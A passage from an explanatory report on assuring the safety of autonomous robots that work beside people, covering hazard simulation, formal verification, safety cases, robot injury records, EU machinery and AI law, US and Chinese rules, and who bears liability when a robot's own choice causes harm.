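This first model deliberately left out timing and treated any overlap between the worker and the running robot as a collision. The researchers therefore replayed the 22 sequences in a three-dimensional simulation. They prescribed only the worker's actions and let the simulated robot react, which showed whether it would really stop in time. Each run received a risk score:

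- 0 if the robot was moving slower than 250 millimetres per second
- *e*^(−*d*) if it was faster and *d* metres from the worker
- 1 plus the collision force divided by the permitted force if it hit the worker at that speed

A fast robot half a metre away scores 0.61, and a collision at half the permitted force scores 1.5.

With the same number of simulation runs (500), the two-step method found significantly more unsafe sequences than searching in simulation alone, but it still missed some. In the first example, the simulation confirmed all 22 sequences that the first model had flagged as unsafe and revealed another that the model had treated as safe. In a more complex assembly task, the two models agreed on 44 unsafe sequences, but the first model raised 39 false alarms and missed 11 real hazards, a fifth of those the researchers knew about. There may have been other hazards that neither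 model contained.

The first model missed one kind of hazard because it didn't represent accidental presses of the start button. In this case, a worker bent over the workpiece pressed the button with an elbow, and the robot hit the worker's head. An analysis of the plant room could similarly include a kneeling worker and a lost radio link but overlook a weakened pipe support. The robot's own choices also make hazards harder to find, because each extra pipe or route it may select adds events that can combine with the workers' actions.

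### Proof, simulation and physical trials

Formal methods use mathematical proof to check a description of a system. In model checking, a program examines every state that the description allows. Engineers could use it to check that the robot never lifts a pipe unless the weight reading is below 30 kilograms. The program either confirms that the decision software always follows this rule or returns a sequence of events that breaks it. Testing can't give the same certainty about the rule, however many hours it runs, but the proof doesn't show that the weight reading is correct.

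*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use*, the RAIN white paper, recommends using the strongest verification methods on the components that matter most for safety. Engineers can then prove properties of the robot's main decisions without proving the whole system correct. The paper argues that ease of checking should be a key factor in choosing decision software, as it should be in choosing a programming language for a safety-critical system. Explicit rules are easier to verify than a trained network, so it advises using opaque machine learning only where necessary. However, a robot with handwritten rules may cope less well with an unexpected pipe or obstacle.

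Proving that a robot is safe enough requires a precise claim, so the white paper recommends that developers define in advance what must be true before each task starts, what should be true afterwards, how the task can fail and how the robot recovers. Developers should be able to trace each safety requirement through the design to the finished robot. For "carry the pipe to the container", the starting conditions might include a clear exit and a working radio link. If either condition fails during the task, the robot should have a defined response instead of inventing one.

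Simulation can cover far more situations than physical trials. The white paper cites a 2017 study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues, who used a crude simulation to reproduce 32 of 33 software bugs from a robot's field test. This is encouraging, but reproducing a known bug is easier than finding an unknown one. Physical trials include real dust, brakes and wet floors, but engineers can run only a few.

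The white paper recommends combining all three methods so that the results of each can be checked against the others. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a research workshop report, describes a robot that hands a person a table leg. The person's gaze, hand position and grip pressure must all be right before the handover. The researchers used formal verification, simulation and physical experiments, and the results of one method improved the models or requirements for another.

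In another case, engineers wrote 20 requirements for a robot arm designed to catch space debris, covering matters such as collisions and grasping force. They deliberately introduced faults and used software monitors to detect them. The arm met requirements in simulation, but the results looked less satisfactory on physical hardware. Without the physical tests, the engineers would have trusted the simulation too much.

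### Building a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. Part of one for the plant room might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The planner selects only loads and routes within the tested range | Model checking of its decision rules | A wrong weight reading or an outdated map |
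| The guard stops the robot for a worker in its path | Staged trials with dummies, in clean air and in dust | Thicker dust than in the trials |
| The robot can stop without dropping its pipe | Brake and gripper tests at full load | Worn brakes or a wetter floor |
| The supervisor can clear a blocked exit | Timed drills in a mock-up | A lost radio link |

The last column matters as much as the evidence because it gives the crew reasons to stop using the robot. If the dust becomes thicker than it was in the trials, the evidence no longer supports the second claim, even if the robot seems to be working normally.

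Combining the evidence is an unsolved problem. Farrell and colleagues ask how results from different methods can support a single argument, whether anyone can calculate an overall confidence, and whether the methods check the same property. For example, a proof might show that the robot stays a metre from workers, measured from its base, while the trials measured that distance from the tip of the pipe. Both results could be correct without supporting the same claim.

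Two of the workshop's 11 case studies are similar to the plant room. One is a small wheeled robot that photographs radioactive areas of a nuclear site. Its design includes a safety system physically separate from the control system, and the engineers used model checking, simulation and monitoring during operation. The other is a drone that inspects mines and must retrace its path and land by itself if it loses the signal. Its safety case draws on laboratory tests and a simulated mine.

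Farrell and colleagues list two problems as still open: providing acceptable assurance for the nuclear robot and getting stronger evidence from harsh underground conditions for the drone. Both projects aim to keep people out of the dangerous area. A robot that works beside people there needs a stronger safety case than either of these machines, and none of the case studies in this report provides one.

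The RAIN white paper sets an even higher standard for letting people near a robot. It requires a demonstration that the robot cannot harm them "under any circumstance, including failures". No robot that carries 30-kilogram steel pipes could literally meet this standard. Elsewhere the paper calls for systems that are "adequately safe". This test is more realistic, but somebody must decide how much risk is acceptable, and the workers who will bear that risk should take part in the decision.

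The paper's more practical advice is to start with remote control and hand over a few decisions at a time. The plant-room robot could start by only recommending the next pipe, so that engineers can compare its choices with the supervisor's before it acts on them. After any change to software or hardware, engineers should recheck the robot against its original design and evidence. The paper also advises against letting a robot keep learning after deployment unless absolutely necessary, because its behaviour could drift from what the engineers tested.

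### What injury records can show

Accident records cover too few robots of the kind discussed here to be strong evidence of safety. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths in the national register of fatal work injuries, or about 1.6 a year. Stationary robots were involved in 83% of the cases. Most victims died when a robot operating under its own power struck them, often during maintenance.

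Newer official data include more mobile robots. Since 2015, US employers under federal jurisdiction have had to report work injuries that lead to an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital stay. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders et al., 2024) found 77 robot accidents in these reports for 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, including many finger amputations, and mobile robots caused the other 23, which mainly fractured legs and feet.

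Neither set of records gives a risk per hour, because nobody counted the hours people spent near robots. A rise in accidents could mean that robots had become more dangerous or that there were more of them. Short accident reports also rarely show whether a robot chose its action or was repeating a program. They leave out back problems that develop over several years and extra radiation doses from a blocked exit.

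A clean record for autonomous robots in the field would prove little for now. Suppose 100 of them each worked 2,000 hours beside one person without a death. The true rate could still be as high as one death in 67,000 hours. American workers suffered about one fatal injury per 57 million hours worked in 2023, so working beside these robots could still be more than 800 times as deadly as the average job.

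The records are more useful for finding hazards than for measuring risk. They suggest that the plant-room safety case should cover collisions between the base and workers' legs, as well as maintenance, when someone may be within reach of an arm that starts unexpectedly.

### European law from January 2027

Standards are generally voluntary, but the EU gives some of them legal weight. When the European Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, engineers call it harmonised, and authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* listed both parts of ISO 10218:2025 on 7 September 2026. According to IBF Solutions, the listing had been in doubt because of an unresolved copyright question after a ruling by the European Court of Justice.

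The listing applies under the old Machinery Directive. The same decision repeals the whole list on 20 January 2027, when a new law replaces the directive, so the presumption lasts only 135 days unless the Commission also lists the standards under the new law. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) set out the standards requested to support the new law, with deadlines that include January 2026 and January 2034. The listing helps only partly in the plant room, because ISO 10218-2 excludes nuclear hazards and the mobility of the robot's base.

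The new law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It exempts machinery in a nuclear installation only if complying could undermine the installation's nuclear safety, which is a narrower exclusion than the standard's. The pipe-carrying robot would therefore probably have to comply.

Several of the Regulation's requirements apply directly to machines that make decisions. A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" and varying levels of autonomy must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. It must not change its own settings in ways that could create a hazard, including while it learns. Where relevant, it must also communicate what it is going to do, and why, in a form operators can understand. The maker's risk assessment must cover hazards that could foreseeably arise as the machine's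 behaviour evolves.

The Regulation defines supervision more narrowly than most robotics research does. The supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine watches it remotely, but not permanently, and receives alerts about dangerous situations. Through this function, the supervisor may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. They may do so only while they can see its working area, directly or through cameras, and its protective devices are operational. The function doesn't include approving a pipe or drawing a route, so those commands would presumably need a separate control function.

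This arrangement fits the evidence on human attention fairly well. The machine must perform its safety functions by itself, even when the supervisor orders an action, so its safety can't depend on someone noticing a stumble on a screen. The Regulation also requires makers to avoid monitoring that needs long concentration.

The rule for a lost link is less clear. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive, but the Regulation doesn't specify whether a two-second radio dropout makes that function inactive. On a strict reading, the robot would have to stop at once, even if it was blocking the only exit. But the Regulation also requires that a failed connection not lead to a hazardous situation. Clearing the exit before stopping seems more consistent with that requirement, though a maker would be wise to get this interpretation confirmed before relying on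 it.

The emergency-stop rule leaves more room for judgment. The device must stop the dangerous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and may trigger protective movements where necessary. This could allow a humanoid to regain its balance before it stops.

### Learned safety functions and the AI Act

Before a machine goes on sale, the European Union's Regulation requires an independent organisation to assess any self-evolving machine-learning system that performs a safety function in it. The requirement applies only to that system, not to the whole robot. A learned person detector that controls the brakes might therefore need this assessment, but a learned planner that only picks pipes would not if a conventional scanner and brake circuit protect the workers.

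The uncertainty comes from the word "self-evolving", which isn't in the Regulation's list of definitions. Engineers may train a network once and then freeze it, so it no longer changes in use. Such a network isn't evolving in the ordinary sense, but it can be just as hard to analyse as one that is. Exempting frozen networks would therefore exclude much of the software that most needs an independent check.

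The EU's AI Act adds requirements for AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery. Under the 2024 text, these requirements start on 2 August 2027. The digital omnibus, an amending package the Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 August 2028. Negotiators also discussed whether machinery makers should meet the AI requirements through the Machinery Regulation instead of complying with both laws separately. For a robot going on sale in early 2027, the Machinery Regulation is more urgent than the AI Act.

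Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. This matters for robots that adapt to people. An employer could probably defend a robot that slows down when a worker seems distressed, but not using the same data to judge the worker's attitude.

### The United States, China and balancing robots

The United States has no federal workplace standard specifically for robots. Employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. They must also follow general rules, such as those on guarding machines and locking off their power during maintenance. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces these rules, doesn't approve robots before they go on sale.

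The American edition of ISO 10218 is voluntary, but OSHA can use such a standard as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard. This puts most of the legal pressure on the employer and gives manufacturers less reason than in Europe to prepare a full safety argument before the first sale, unless customers or insurers ask for one.

Rules for fixed robot arms are a poor fit for robots that fall over when they lose power. ISO is still developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. Until it is finished, makers of humanoids have to base their safety arguments on general machinery standards and their own tests.

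China's six standards for humanoid robots take effect on 1 April 2027, with guidance that robots walk no faster than 0.5 metres per second near people. That speed isn't safe for every robot. If a 60-kilogram humanoid walks into somebody's chest with its whole weight moving, the limit under the contact formula in ISO/TS 15066 is only about 0.36 metres per second. Limiting walking speed also doesn't protect people from a falling robot. If a 1.2-metre robot topples like a rigid rod, its top hits the floor at about 5.9 metres per second.

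### Who is responsible when the robot chose

Suppose the robot takes the short route behind the kneeling worker and breaks the worker's leg. No person chose that route at that moment, but people made the decisions that led to it. The law doesn't treat the robot as a person, so responsibility has to fall on those people or their organisations.

| Party | Decisions before the accident | Strongest reason to hold it responsible |
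|---|---|---|
| Maker | How the planner weighs injury against delay | It set the penalty for a collision too low |
| Integrator | Which routes, loads and speeds the robot may choose | It allowed a route that nobody had assessed |
| Employer | Where the robot works, with which crew and training | It used the robot in thicker dust than the safety case allowed |
| Supervisor | Whether to approve or stop the movement | They saw the danger, had time to act and did nothing |

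More than one party can be responsible for the same accident. A maker can't avoid its share of responsibility by arguing that the robot made the decision, because the maker designed how the robot decides. But the maker has a better defence if the employer disabled the guard or ignored the limits in the instructions.

Under the European Union's Regulation, a company that builds a machine for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. So does an integrator that combines an arm, a base and a gripper into one machine and sells it under its own name. An employer can take on the manufacturer's duties by substantially modifying a robot, for example by fitting a saw that the manufacturer did not plan for and that requires new guards linked to the safety controls. The robot's own choice of a heavier pipe would not normally count as a modification, because nobody has altered the machine.

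Separate rules govern compensation for injuries. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. When deciding whether a product was defective, courts have to consider the effect of its ability to keep learning. In the United States, workers' compensation usually prevents employees from suing their employer over an accident, so they have more reason to sue the robot's maker or integrator.

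To establish what went wrong, investigators would want records of the robot's estimate of the worker's position, the routes it compared and the commands the guard changed. The Machinery Regulation requires software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines to record data on safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. But this data is kept only to show authorities that the machine complies with the law, so the requirement doesn't itself give an injured worker access to it. The worker may have to ask a court to order its disclosure. The requirement also doesn't clearly cover an ordinary planner that performs no safety function, although the planner's choice of route may have caused the accident. The employer should therefore require the records investigators would want in the purchase contract.

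The supervisor is the easiest person to blame for an accident because their name is on the approval. Blaming them is fair only if they had the information and time to prevent the accident. Otherwise, whoever designed or accepted the arrangement is responsible.
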